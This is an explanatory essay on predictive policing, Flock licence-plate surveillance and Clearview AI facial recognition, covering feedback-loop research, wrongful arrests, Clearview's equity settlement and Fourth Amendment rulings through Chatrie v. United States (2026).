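On the sixth day A has a 71 percent chance of getting the patrol, although the districts are identical and A is ahead only by luck. In the long run the split can settle anywhere, and from this starting point a split near 95 to 5 is as likely as one near 50 to 50. With a longer history luck matters less, but any existing imbalance persists. If earlier patrols had left A with 600 records and B with 400, A would keep getting about 60 percent of the patrols.

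The result is worse if police always go to the district with the most records, which is closer to what a map of the top 20 squares encourages. District A would then get every patrol from the first day.

If an officer finds a crime on 10 percent of visits to one district and 11 percent of visits to another, Ensign and colleagues prove that the officer eventually goes only to the second. This can take a long time. If each district started with 100 records, the second would have roughly 1,260 by the time the first had 1,000. It would then get 56 percent of the patrols, when a share proportional to crime would be 52 percent. The shift is faster when old records expire, as they do after 365 days in PredPol. In a simulation using figures from Oakland, California, and expiring records, the officer ended up always going to the busier of two districts, which had only 57 percent of the crime.

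Ensign and colleagues also propose fixing the feedback problem by discarding records in proportion to how often police visit an area. If officers go to area A 90 times and area B 10 times and find a crime each time, A gets 90 new records and B gets 10. The software then drops 90 percent of A's records and 10 percent of B's, which leaves nine each. In the simulations, this brought patrols back into line with crime. A vendor could apply it without changing the prediction formula.

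### The Oakland study

Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested PredPol's published formula on Oakland police records of drug crime from 2010 and 2011. They used census data and a national health survey to estimate where drug users lived. Lum summarised the study in *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a non-profit organisation of statisticians.

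Police had made about 200 times as many drug arrests in West Oakland and around International Boulevard as elsewhere, although estimated drug use was spread much more evenly across the city, according to Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland*. In a simulation, the predictive policing formula sent patrols back to the same districts, where most residents were Black or Latino. When the simulated officers found more crime there, the formula directed even more patrols to those districts.

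PredPol's defenders objected that the company didn't predict drug crime. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum and Isaac reply that they chose drugs because health surveys give a measure of drug use that doesn't come from the police. This is a good reason, but the choice makes their Oakland study close to a worst case for feedback, because police discover most drug crime by looking for it, whereas they usually learn of a burglary when the victim calls. Motherboard reported that Oakland's police decided against buying prediction software and that nearby Richmond and Milpitas dropped PredPol.

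### Whether victims' reports solve the problem

Brantingham and colleagues respond to the feedback problem mainly by arguing that the data come from victims' calls. The Los Angeles trial used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which officers don't generate by patrolling.

The model of Ensign and colleagues can be used to test this reply. In the Oakland example, the busier district should get 57 percent of patrols but gets 100 percent when the software learns only from what officers find. If residents' reports carry half the weight and match the true crime rate, the model gives the district about 60 percent. These reports therefore remove most of the loop's effect in this case, and a system that ignored officers' discoveries would have no loop.

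But the calculation assumes that people everywhere report crime at the same rate. Suppose two districts each have 100 burglaries a year, but victims report 60 in one and 30 in the other. The software would send two thirds of the patrols to the first district for as long as the difference lasted. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova simulated unequal reporting with survey data from Bogotá, Colombia, in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (2021). Predicted hot spots moved from districts with a lot of crime and little reporting to districts where people reported more.

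Uneven crime reporting harms different groups in different places. People who distrust the police may report less, and their streets then get too little protection. In the United States, a 2012 federal report cited by The Markup found that Black, Latino and poorer victims were more likely to report crimes than white and richer ones. Software that learned from those reports would send too many patrols to their neighbourhoods. A city can't easily correct either error, because it doesn't know how many crimes went unreported. A method in *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) can flag areas whose reporting looks unusual compared with similar areas, but it can't estimate the number of unreported crimes.

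*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compares PredPol's method with the hot spot maps that police would otherwise use. The study simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore under eight sets of conditions, some with victims' reports and some without. PredPol detected the most crime on average in seven of the eight, and had the smallest gap between patrols in Black and white neighbourhoods in five. Both methods produced feedback loops, but PredPol's bias grew faster, so its advantage might not last. In some runs the excess patrols went to white neighbourhoods. The simulation used the same 40 percent reporting rate for every neighbourhood, so it can't show what happens when rates differ.

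Brantingham and colleagues studied real patrols in the Los Angeles trial, comparing arrests on days when officers used the software's predictions with arrests on days when they used analysts' maps. They found no significant difference in the proportions of Black, Latino and white people arrested. Arrests roughly doubled inside the software's squares, but so did crime. This suggests that switching from analysts to software didn't worsen racial disparities in arrests. It doesn't show that the arrests were fair, as the researchers acknowledge, because the analysts' maps could carry the same bias. The trial also ran for less than a year in each division, and a feedback loop could take longer to develop.

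PredPol said leaving race out of its data "eliminates the possibility for privacy or civil rights violations". The Markup (2021) and the technology site Gizmodo analysed the company's predictions for 38 cities and found they fell disproportionately on low-income, Black and Latino neighbourhoods. A formula can produce that pattern without race data because neighbourhoods differ in racial makeup. The analysis didn't measure how much of the pattern reflected real crime. The reporters could do the analysis only because they found the predictions on an unprotected server linked from a page on the Los Angeles police website.

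### How PredPol ended, and who answered for it

Los Angeles, where the trial had taken place, stopped using PredPol in April 2020, citing its cost during the pandemic. Santa Cruz, California, an early customer, banned predictive policing that June. PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and moved towards software for managing patrols. San Ramon, California, bought the cheapest of three packages the company offered its police in 2022, and only the most expensive one included automated predictions.

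Geolitica closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, the maker of ShotSpotter, hired Geolitica's engineers but not its senior managers, took over its customers and acquired some of its intellectual property. SoundThinking told The Markup that it had not bought any crime prediction code. Geolitica didn't announce the closure on its website or answer the reporters' questions about Plainfield.

The company lost customers, and some of its founders defended the method in academic journals, but it seems no court or regulator ever made it justify its predictions. Part of the reason is that residents who saw more patrol cars had no way to learn that software had sent them, and defendants had no prediction to challenge. The Markup asked the 37 other police forces whose predictions it had analysed whether any arrest had come directly from one, and none could name a case. Associations of defence lawyers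 and prosecutors couldn't recall a trial that involved one either.

### Lists of people

People on a police list can be identified and can complain. Chicago's list began in 2013 with about 400 people. According to an account in the AI Incident Database, an algorithm had used arrest data and locations to rate them the most likely to be involved in violent crime. An officer visited one of them unannounced, a 22-year-old named Robert McDaniel who had no record of violence, and told him to commit no more crimes.

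In 2016, the three researchers who had studied Shreveport for RAND evaluated the Chicago list. People on it were no less likely to be shot or killed than similar people who weren't, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting, perhaps because police used a list meant for prevention as a list of suspects. Three of the 405 people murdered in the year after the list started were on it. The murder rate among people on the list was more than 40 times that of the city as a whole, but the list missed more than 99 percent of the victims.

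Later versions scored nearly 400,000 people. Chicago police stopped using the scores in November 2019, and two months later the city's inspector general reported that the scores were unreliable and counted arrests that never led to a conviction.

Los Angeles's LASER programme started in 2011 with federal money. Analysts used Palantir's software to compile bulletins on "chronic offenders". A person got five points for each of several criteria, such as gang membership or an arrest with a handgun, and one point for every recent police contact. A stop could therefore raise a person's score and lead to another stop, the same feedback loop that can occur with districts. The programme's research partner credited it with a fall in violence in an early evaluation. In March 2019 the police force's inspector general found that 44 percent of the people labelled chronic offenders had one arrest or none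 for violent crime, and that poor records made the programme's effect hard to judge. The police ended the programme the following month.

The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, also scored people by their criminal records, including charges that prosecutors had dropped. Deputies then visited them repeatedly, often at night, and fined some families for things like long grass. The Tampa Bay Times reported in 2020 that the programme had targeted nearly 1,000 people in five years, and that at least one in ten was under 18. Property crime in Pasco had fallen, but by about as much as in neighbouring counties. Four residents sued with the help of the Institute for Justice. The sheriff's office had already ended the programme when it settled in December 2024, admitting that it had violated the residents' constitutional rights and paying $105,000.

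Chicago and Los Angeles closed their lists around the time inspectors examined them, and Pasco County had to answer in court. The inspectors and the court could demand records from public agencies. No company had to explain itself in any of these cases, though Palantir had supplied software for LASER. The European Union has since banned some predictions about individuals.

### Alerts about suspicious movements

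Newer predictive software searches plate reader scans for travel patterns it classifies as suspicious and reports the cars to police, without needing a map of past crimes or a list of people. *Mass Surveillance for Profit* (Schwartzberg, 2025) describes Flock's version. One tool, announced in 2025, alerts police to vehicles that Flock cameras have recorded in several states, and another finds cars that often travel together.

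The Associated Press reported in November 2025 that the US Border Patrol also used an algorithm to flag drivers across the country based on their origin, destination and route. Agents then passed tips to local police, who stopped the cars for minor traffic offences. A driver stopped this way might never learn that an algorithm was involved, just as residents never learned about PredPol's squares.

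A hot list alert starts with a person who decided that a particular car was wanted, and an officer can check with that person's police force. When software flags a route as suspicious, the officer has only its output to go on. These flags are also likely to have low precision, as plate reader alerts do, because so few drivers are carrying anything illegal.

Where the cameras stand also affects who looks suspicious. Towns and businesses that rent the cameras choose where to put them, and a driver who passes 30 on the way to work leaves a much fuller pattern than one who passes three. If police record only the stops that turn up drugs or cash, the software will seem accurate, and the vendor will have success stories to publish. Police could avoid this by also recording the stops where they found nothing.

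## Facial recognition: Clearview AI, wrongful arrests and an unusual settlement

Unlike software that flags suspicious routes, which leads police to a car, facial recognition leads them to a named person, who may live a thousand miles from the crime.

### From a photograph to a name

Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma, spent six months in jail over fraudulent bank withdrawals in Maryland, a state she had never visited. *More Than a Dozen Wrongful Arrests*, an ACLU article by Yu and Wessler, describes how police got her name.

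Facial recognition software finds the face in a picture, such as one from a bank's security camera, and turns it into a template, a list of numbers that describes the face. It compares this template with those of all the photographs in a database, scores each for similarity and returns the closest matches, usually in order. A person then looks through these candidates and picks one or rejects them all. Police are supposed to treat the choice as a lead and find other evidence before arresting anyone.

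The bank's investigator had sent the picture to a national email list of police and private investigators. Somebody on the list ran a search and replied with Williams's name and photograph. Police in one Maryland county learned that the name came from facial recognition, but not who had run the search or how. Police in two other counties were told only that somebody had "recognized" her. The detectives compared the two photographs, thought the women looked alike and didn't check whether Williams could have been in Maryland. She had been in Oklahoma, and her social media posts from the time were tagged there.

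The detectives' comparison added very little, because the software had already picked Williams out for looking like the suspect.

### Why a bigger database has more lookalikes

The software counts two photographs as a match if their similarity score passes a threshold. The false match rate is the share of pairs showing two different people that pass anyway. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests these systems, uses a default rate of one in a million, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1*. At that rate, the expected number of wrong matches in a search is:

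photographs in the database × false match rate

- 1 million police mugshots: 1 wrong match
- 12 million mugshots: 12 wrong matches
- 10 billion photographs, about the size of Clearview AI's database in October 2021: 10,000 wrong matches

The last figure overstates the number of people, since Clearview often has several photographs of the same person. But even if it had only one photograph of each of the 340 million people in the United States, about 340 of them would match a given suspect by chance.

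A company can set a stricter threshold. To expect only one wrong match among 10 billion photographs, it would need a false match rate of one in 10 billion. The software would then miss more correct matches, particularly in blurred pictures. If the suspect isn't in the database, every candidate is wrong, however high the top one scores.

### How Clearview built its database

Hoan Ton-That and Richard Schwartz founded Clearview in 2017. The company copied photographs from public websites, including social media, without asking the people in them. An officer who uploads a picture gets back other photographs of the same face, with links to the pages where they appeared. Those pages can reveal the person's name, and sometimes their friends, religion or politics.

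Clearview AI's database held three billion images when The New York Times exposed the company in January 2020. By September 2024, the Dutch data protection authority said it held more than 30 billion.

Clearview grew partly by giving individual officers 30-day free trials, which even their police chiefs might not have known about. Officers who liked the tool then asked their departments to pay for it. The company said in early 2020 that more than 600 police agencies had started using it in the previous year.

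Peter Thiel was an early investor in Clearview. In 2021 the company raised $30 million at a valuation of $130 million but didn't name the new investors, so residents couldn't find out who else was financing a search engine for their faces. Clearview, with an estimated value of $225 million in January 2024, is still small next to Flock.

Paid subscriptions to Clearview AI can be cheap. The sheriff's office in Jefferson Parish, Louisiana, paid about $25,000 a year. Pipitone reports in *BNA Police Have Used Clearview AI Facial Recognition Since 2020* that the police at Nashville's airport have been customers since May of that year.

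Federal agencies also buy Clearview. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has spent heavily on it and signed a $3.75 million contract in September 2025, according to Cushing and Masnick in *Clearview stories*. The stated purposes were child exploitation cases and assaults on officers. Kimery (2026) reported in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* that Clearview was running at the Bureau of Indian Affairs months before the bureau published notice of its plan to buy six accounts without competitive bidding. The accounts were for finding missing people.

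Clearview has also built a prototype that researches a matched person's online identity, background and associates, according to *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition* (Kimery, 2026). If the match is wrong, the officer would receive a detailed file on an innocent person, and the detail could make the match look more convincing.

### What the accuracy tests measure

The best software is now very accurate on good photographs. In 2024 an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC failed to find the right person in only 0.15 percent of searches at NIST's chosen false alarm rate, according to ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced top results in NIST's latest test. The trade site asmag reports that the company placed first in every mugshot category, including a search of 12 million people.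 Clearview's algorithm ranked near the top when NIST tested it in 2021.

Police often search with much worse pictures than those used to test the software. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) used a main test set of 26.6 million "reasonably well controlled" portraits, along with three smaller sets of less controlled photographs. NIST's 2019 study of demographic differences used 18.27 million images from the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI, none of them taken from social media or surveillance video. A bank camera films moving customers from above, and they may be wearing hats, so a vendor's score on mugshots is weak evidence of how well its software will identify them.

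A police force may also be using an older version of the software than the one that did well in testing. In a later presentation, Grother, who leads NIST's testing, listed the continued use of old algorithms as a risk.

The 2019 study found that many algorithms wrongly matched Black and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones when comparing two photographs. In database searches, Black women had the highest rates of false matches. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* reports that differences were "undetectable" in the most accurate algorithms, and that database search software from six suppliers showed no detectable difference in false positives. The trade group's point is fair, and it means that bias is avoidable, but a council would have to ask whether its police force bought from one of those six. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*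 also found that missed matches depend strongly on image quality, which a better algorithm can only partly fix.

### The wrongful arrests

The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) counted 15 people in the United States whom police had wrongly arrested after a false facial recognition match by June 2026. An earlier article by Wessler counted seven. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* found at least nine documented cases by March 2026. The 14 cases that Yu and Wessler name don't include that of a 61-year-old Texan arrested for a Houston robbery. He says he was on the other side of the country during the robbery and was assaulted in jail (The Star's *Man assaulted in jail after AI technology wrongfully identifies him in robbery* (2024)).

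These are minimum counts, because defendants often don't know that police used the software. Miami police ran 2,500 searches between 2020 and 2024, which led to at least 186 arrests and 50 convictions, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in the AI Incident Database. Fewer than 7 percent of defendants were told about the searches. If that share applies to the 186 arrests, at most 13 people knew there was a match to challenge.

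In most of the known cases, an ordinary check would have cleared the person.

| Person arrested | Where the case began | What should have stopped the arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks, 2019 | Woodbridge, New Jersey | Police didn't wait for DNA and fingerprint results, which pointed to someone else |
| Michael Oliver, 2019 | Detroit | His arms were covered in tattoos, unlike the suspect's |
| Porcha Woodruff, 2023 | Detroit | She was eight months pregnant, and the suspect on video wasn't |
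| Robert Dillon, 2024 | Jacksonville Beach, Florida | He lived more than 300 miles away |
| Trevis Williams, 2025 | New York City | He was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect |
| Angela Lipps, 2025 | Fargo, North Dakota | She lived in Tennessee, and bank records later helped to clear her |

Lipps, also a grandmother, spent about six months in custody and is suing for $10 million, according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026). Lacsina reported in *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million* that police acknowledged mistakes in the investigation.

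In at least seven of the cases, police put the software's candidate into a photo line-up and a witness picked that person. The witness's choice is mostly not independent evidence, because the software has already searched a huge number of faces for the one most like the suspect, and the other faces in the line-up are fillers. A witness who remembers the suspect fairly well is likely to choose the lookalike.

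Dillon's arrest followed this pattern. Police ran a facial recognition search on grainy pictures from a McDonald's, and a restaurant employee then chose Dillon from a line-up. A search of licence plate scans had not found his car near the scene, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. That wouldn't prove he was elsewhere, but a judge deciding on a warrant would want to know it. The ACLU alleges that police concealed evidence in his favour.

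High scores can also mislead officers. In Reno, Nevada, police held Jason Killinger for 12 hours as a suspected trespasser after a system reported a "100 percent match" (Wilkins, in *Man Suing City After AI Camera Flags Him For Wrongful Arrest*). A score measures how alike two pictures are, but the probability that they show the same person also depends on how many other people the software compared.

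### What the arrested people won

Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in January 2020 over a false facial recognition match, settled with the city in 2024 for $300,000 and a change in police rules. Detroit officers can no longer seek an arrest warrant based only on a facial recognition lead and a photo line-up. The rule directly addresses the line-up problem, and Indiana has since put a similar protection into state law. Detroit's software came from DataWorks Plus, not Clearview.

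Randal Quran Reid's case did involve a Clearview customer. Georgia police arrested him in November 2022 on a warrant from Jefferson Parish, Louisiana, and he spent nearly a week in jail. The sheriff's office settled with him in 2025. In Toledo, the arresting officer settled with Brandon Upchurch. The vendor did not settle in either case.

Alain Vizcay Osorio's lawsuit may lead a court to set a broader rule. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested him in 2024 on suspicion of trying to cash a fraudulent cheque, and prosecutors dropped the case after he showed that he hadn't been at the bank. In November 2026 a federal judge, S. Chad Meredith, refused to dismiss his lawsuit against the detective, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Meredith wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated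 conclusion by AI", and found that the detective didn't have qualified immunity, which protects officials from lawsuits unless they broke clearly established law. The detective denies wrongdoing, and the case hasn't gone to trial.

Florence and many of the other forces already had a policy that a match is only a lead, and it didn't prevent the arrests. A rule that judges enforce when police ask for a warrant should work better, provided police tell them about the search.

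### The police case for the tool

Facial recognition can identify people whom investigators can't identify any other way. Clearview AI's *Long Island Missing Child Rescue Operation* (October 2026) announced that a joint operation had located 34 missing children and teenagers. The announcement is advertising, and operations like this use many kinds of detective work, so the total doesn't show how many children the software found. But in child exploitation cases, an investigator may have only a victim's face to go on. Forbes reported in 2023 that Homeland Security had used Clearview on thousands of old cases of this kind.

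Clearview's tool can also help clear people. Andrew Conlyn, a Florida man charged over a fatal car crash, said he had been the passenger. His lawyer used the tool to identify a passer-by who had pulled Conlyn from the wreck, and prosecutors dropped the charges after the passer-by confirmed his account.

In Miami, about 7 in 100 searches led to an arrest and 2 in 100 to a conviction, which gives some idea of ordinary use. These rates don't show how many of the convictions police would have got without facial recognition, or whether any of the people arrested were innocent. Nobody has counted the searches nationwide or checked the arrests that never reached a reporter, so the fifteen known wrongful arrests, though few for a whole country, don't show how often searches lead to one.

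The harm from a wrong match depends on what police do next. If they are looking for a missing child, they waste a phone call or a visit. If they are looking for a thief and ask for a warrant, an innocent person may spend six months in jail. The case for the tool is therefore much stronger when police treat a match as a lead to investigate than when they treat it as conclusive.

### The 2022 limits on Clearview's sales

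Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act is unusually strict. It requires a company to get written consent before collecting a person's face geometry, and it lets people sue for $1,000 per negligent violation or $5,000 per reckless or intentional one. The ACLU sued Clearview under this law in May 2020 and settled two years later.

The settlement permanently bars Clearview from giving private companies and individuals anywhere in the United States access to its database, unless it complies with the Illinois law. It also bars access for government employees acting outside their official duties, which ended part of its free trial business. Clearview may not serve state or local agencies in Illinois for five years, a ban that should expire in 2027. Illinois residents can ask Clearview to block their pictures from search results, but they have to upload a photograph.

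Since then, Clearview's customers have been government agencies and their contractors. The ACLU therefore won protection against shops and stalkers using the product, but police outside Illinois kept access to it.

### Paying victims with a share of the company

People whose photographs Clearview had collected also brought class actions, in which a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone affected. The class covered nearly everyone in the country whose face was online. Clearview couldn't pay a large sum, so the lawyers negotiated a payment equal to 23 percent of the company's value.

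The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *In re Clearview AI, Inc., Consumer Privacy Litigation*, Judge Sharon Johnson Coleman's decision of March 2025, approved the deal. On the January 2024 valuation, the arithmetic was:

- Class's stake: 23% × $225 million = $51.75 million
- Left after lawyers' fees of 39.1%: about $31.5 million

The administrator expected 65,000 to 125,000 valid claims, which would mean an average payment of roughly $250 to $485. Claimants from Illinois would get ten shares, those from California, New York and Virginia five, and everybody else one. If there were 100,000 claimants, with 20,000 from Illinois, 30,000 from the other three states and 50,000 from elsewhere, an Illinois claimant would get about $790 and someone in Ohio about $79.

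The class would be paid if Clearview were sold or listed on a stock exchange, or if a court-appointed settlement master sold the claim to someone else. Until 30 September 2027, the master could instead demand 17 percent of Clearview's revenue since the approval. Clearview would need $304 million in revenue over about two and a half years for that share to reach $51.75 million. According to Biometric Update's *Clearview fights to give away 23% of facial recognition business*, Clearview's representative described the company in court as a start-up with "not enough revenue to explode yet". The cash option was therefore probably worth much less than $51.75 million.

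This remedy is awkward because the victims gain when the company does more of what they sued over. If Clearview's value rose to $1 billion because more police forces and immigration agents searched more faces, the victims' stake would be worth $230 million before any dilution by new investors. Public Citizen, whose lawyers represented two objectors, argued that the deal in effect made class members endorse the conduct they had called unlawful. One objector, named Lee, wrote to the court, "I don't care if Clearview goes bankrupt." The deal did not stop Clearview from using class members' pictures. Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025) reported that a bipartisan group of states asked for at least a nationwide right to opt out.

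The class would also have taken on an investor's risk without getting a vote in the company. The settlement master could inspect Clearview's books and interview its managers twice a year to protect the payment, but he had no role in asking how police used the matches.

Coleman approved the settlement mainly because she thought the class would otherwise get nothing. The retired judge who mediated had seen Clearview's finances and doubted that it could survive through a trial. If it went bankrupt, some of its lenders would have first claim on its technology. A ban on its business was also unlikely, since the Illinois law doesn't reach conduct in other states, the claims under other laws were untested and the ACLU had already won the most obvious limits. Only 16 class members objected and 1,008 opted out. Coleman acknowledged that the settlement left open whether Clearview's business could be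 reconciled with constitutional privacy rights.

In July 2026 a federal appeals court cancelled the approval of the settlement (*In re Clearview AI*, Hamilton 2026). The court accepted the payment in company value and the lack of a ban, but objected to how the lawyers had divided the money. Every plaintiff who signed came from a state that got five or ten shares, so nobody had bargained for the people who would get one share. All eight of the original representatives had refused the deal, and the lead lawyers had replaced them.

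The case went back to Coleman. The parties could propose a similar deal with a separate representative for the rest of the country, but she would have to examine Clearview's revenue herself before approving it.

The choice between compensation and a ban will come up again with other start-ups. A company that has spent its investors' money on growth may have little left for the people it harmed, so a court that wants them paid needs the company to survive. If lawmakers had set the limits beforehand, the class wouldn't have had to choose between being paid and getting a ban.

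### Fines abroad

European regulators ordered Clearview to stop. France, Italy and Greece each fined it €20 million in 2022 for processing people's faces without a legal basis, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview hadn't shown that it had obeyed the order. With a British fine of £7.5 million, the total is about half of the company's 2024 valuation.

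Clearview says that it has no office or customers in the European Union and that EU law doesn't apply to it. The Austrian privacy group noyb complained in October 2025 that the authorities had found no way to enforce the fines. The EU has also banned building face databases by untargeted scraping, but that ban is similarly hard to enforce against a company that is in the United States and keeps its assets there.

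Britain is the exception, because Clearview has fought the fine in court there. A tribunal overturned it in 2023, but a higher tribunal revived the case in 2025. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports that the company was still contesting the case in October 2026. Clearview argues that its technology doesn't monitor people's behaviour, and that an order to delete their data could end its business.

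## What the courts can do about police and vendors

American courts can enforce orders against American police forces and companies, whereas European regulators have struggled to collect their fines from Clearview. But the courts act only when somebody brings a case. A criminal defendant can argue that police needed a warrant to look up a car's movements, and an innocent person whom police stopped or arrested can sue for damages.

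### When police need a warrant for location data

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. Police usually need a warrant to search for evidence of a crime, and a judge may grant one only if police show a fair probability of finding evidence and specify what they will search. If something doesn't count as a search, the Amendment doesn't restrict it, and an officer needs no reason to do it. To decide what counts as a search, the Supreme Court has mostly asked since 1967 whether police intruded on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable.

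In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), police hid a radio beeper in a drum of chloroform and followed the car carrying it from Minnesota to Wisconsin. The Supreme Court ruled that this was not a search, because anybody could have watched the car on public roads. It left open whether the answer would change if police could one day track everybody around the clock.

In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police had attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car and recorded its movements for 28 days. All nine justices agreed that this was a search. Five relied on the physical attachment, and an overlapping group of five thought that tracking a car for so long invaded the driver's privacy even on public roads.

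In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police obtained a robbery suspect's past locations from phone companies without a warrant. The Supreme Court held that getting seven days of these records was a search. It reasoned that people carry their phones into homes and doctors' offices, and that the records let police look back at anyone's movements without having chosen a suspect in advance.

In 2021 the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied *Carpenter* to aerial photographs of Baltimore and held, by 8 votes to 7, that police needed a warrant to use them. A private company had flown planes over the city in daylight, photographing most of it every second, and kept the pictures for 45 days. A charity set up by a Texas billionaire and his wife had paid for the flights. Each person appeared only as a dot, but analysts could follow a dot to a house or match it with data from a license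 plate reader on the ground.

### What *Chatrie* decided

The latest major ruling, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), arose from a $195,000 robbery at a credit union in Virginia. Police had no suspect, so they got a warrant ordering Google to produce data on every phone within 150 metres of the building in the half hour before or after the robbery. The data came from Location History, a Google service that recorded a phone's position about every two minutes. Google's first list covered 19 users. Police narrowed it to nine, asked for two hours of their movements, and then got three names, including Okello Chatrie's.

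On 29 June 2026, the Court held by 6 votes to 3 that police conduct a search when they obtain a person's Location History from Google, even if the data cover only two hours. Four justices joined Elena Kagan's opinion. Neil Gorsuch reached the same result because he considered the data Chatrie's property.

The Court sent the question of whether the warrant was valid back to the Fourth Circuit without deciding it. The Fourth Circuit has since scheduled argument, according to Mealey's *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case* (2026). Chatrie may well stay convicted even if the warrant is found invalid, because courts usually admit evidence that officers gathered while relying on a warrant in good faith.

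The government had argued that two hours of data was too little to count as a search. Kagan answered that the Fourth Amendment applies no matter how little police learn. An officer who opens a front door a crack and sees only a rug has still searched the house. She also reasoned that a short time window offers little protection when police can choose any two hours from a complete record, and that a minimum duration would leave courts guessing whether a search began after two hours, six hours or a day.

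But Kagan did not overrule *Knotts*. She distinguished it partly because the beeper in that case followed a car on public roads, whereas a phone also goes indoors. Police can search plate-reader records afterwards, as they could Google's, but those records cover only cars on public roads.

### Whether a plate search is a search

In *Automated License Plate Readers and the Fourth Amendment*, Flock Safety argues that its cameras photograph cars on public roads, that a licence plate exists to identify a car to strangers, and that a fixed camera captures the plate only as it passes rather than following the car continuously. In January 2026 the company's chief lawyer said that more than 30 state and federal courts had found that using fixed readers is not a search (Flock Safety's *Federal Court in Norfolk, VA Upholds Constitutionality of License Plate Recognition Technology* (2026)). Those rulings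 came before *Chatrie*.

The opposing argument is that enough photographs add up to a record of somebody's life. A few pictures of one car near a cancer clinic, a mosque or a lover's flat can reveal a secret that no single passer-by would notice. Police can also search weeks of past scans for anybody's car, the kind of power that troubled the Court in *Carpenter*. Coin Center's *Flock is different* points out that drivers can leave their phones at home but must by law display a plate.

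Plate scans still record far fewer locations than phones do. Google recorded about 720 positions a day per phone, or 21,600 in a 30-day month. In an Oklahoma case, a month of plate scans gave a deputy more than 50 sightings of one car, about 400 times fewer. How much those sightings reveal depends on where the cameras are.

Three federal trial judges reached different results within about three months:

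| Ruling | What police obtained | Was it a search? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, September 2026 | Four photographs from each of two cities' cameras | No | Police couldn't reconstruct the driver's complete routes |
| Oklahoma, October 2026 | A month of scans, with over 50 sightings in several states | Yes | People can reasonably expect freedom from dragnet surveillance |
| Alabama, November 2026 | Results of a plate database query | No | The cameras took snapshots on public roads |

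The California case involved two kidnappings. In Reason's *Use of Flock Cameras Is Not a Fourth Amendment "Search"* (2026), the law professor Orin Kerr called the decision the first on Flock since *Chatrie* that he knew of. In the Oklahoma case, a deputy seems to have looked up the car only because it had a California plate. Judge Sara Hill excluded the evidence. Hers was the first ruling in the country against a Flock search, according to R Street Institute's *Every Car, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026). Flock expects a higher court to overturn her ruling.

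The Alabama judge, Bill Lewis, rejected Hill's reasoning and said he couldn't speculate about what Flock's system might do in the future, according to *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026). That is a reasonable rule for most cases, but in *Carpenter* the Court said that judges should take account of more sophisticated systems already in use or in development.

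The California judge's reason looks weaker after *Chatrie*, because Kagan refused to make a search depend on how much police found. A better reason is that the cars were on public roads. *Jones* offers a middle position, under which long tracking on public roads is a search but a few sightings aren't. Judges would then have to decide how many sightings are too many, and Kagan declined to draw that kind of line for phones.

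Appeals courts are now considering whether police use of license plate readers is constitutional. One in Chicago has ruled that the readers don't necessarily amount to unconstitutional tracking (Bilyk (2026), *IL license plate cameras aren’t unconstitutional surveillance*). The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, heard a similar case in July and had not ruled by mid-September. In the Sixth Circuit, EFF and the ACLU filed a brief on 9 November asking the court to require a warrant for plate reader searches (Crocker (2026), *We’re Asking an Appeals Court to Require a Warrant for ALPR Searches*). The trial judge in that case had called the question "close and difficult" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio, *United States v. Sturdivant*).

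The law professor Matthew Tokson thinks the trend favours drivers (Tokson, *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, 2026), but most federal rulings since *Chatrie* have gone against them. Few judges have ruled, though, and none of the rulings settles the matter nationally.

A warrant rule would change searches of past scans but probably not hot list alerts, since checking a passing car against a list of stolen ones doesn't reveal where it has been. In the Texas abortion case, the sheriff's office would have had to persuade a judge that it had evidence of a crime, and prosecutors had concluded they couldn't charge the woman. The sergeant could still have claimed an emergency, which *Chatrie* leaves as an exception, but he would have had to defend that claim if the woman challenged it.

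### The Norfolk and San Jose suits

Excluding evidence helps only criminal defendants. The Institute for Justice sues on behalf of ordinary drivers, asking judges to stop police from using the cameras without a warrant.

Two people whose cars Flock license plate cameras had photographed hundreds of times sued Norfolk, Virginia, in October 2024. Judge Mark Davis refused to dismiss the case early on, but ruled for the city on 27 January 2026, days before the trial (Farivar (2026), in *Angry Norfolk residents lose lawsuit to stop Flock license plate scanners*). He found the plaintiffs hadn't shown that the nearly 200 cameras could track the whole of their movements.

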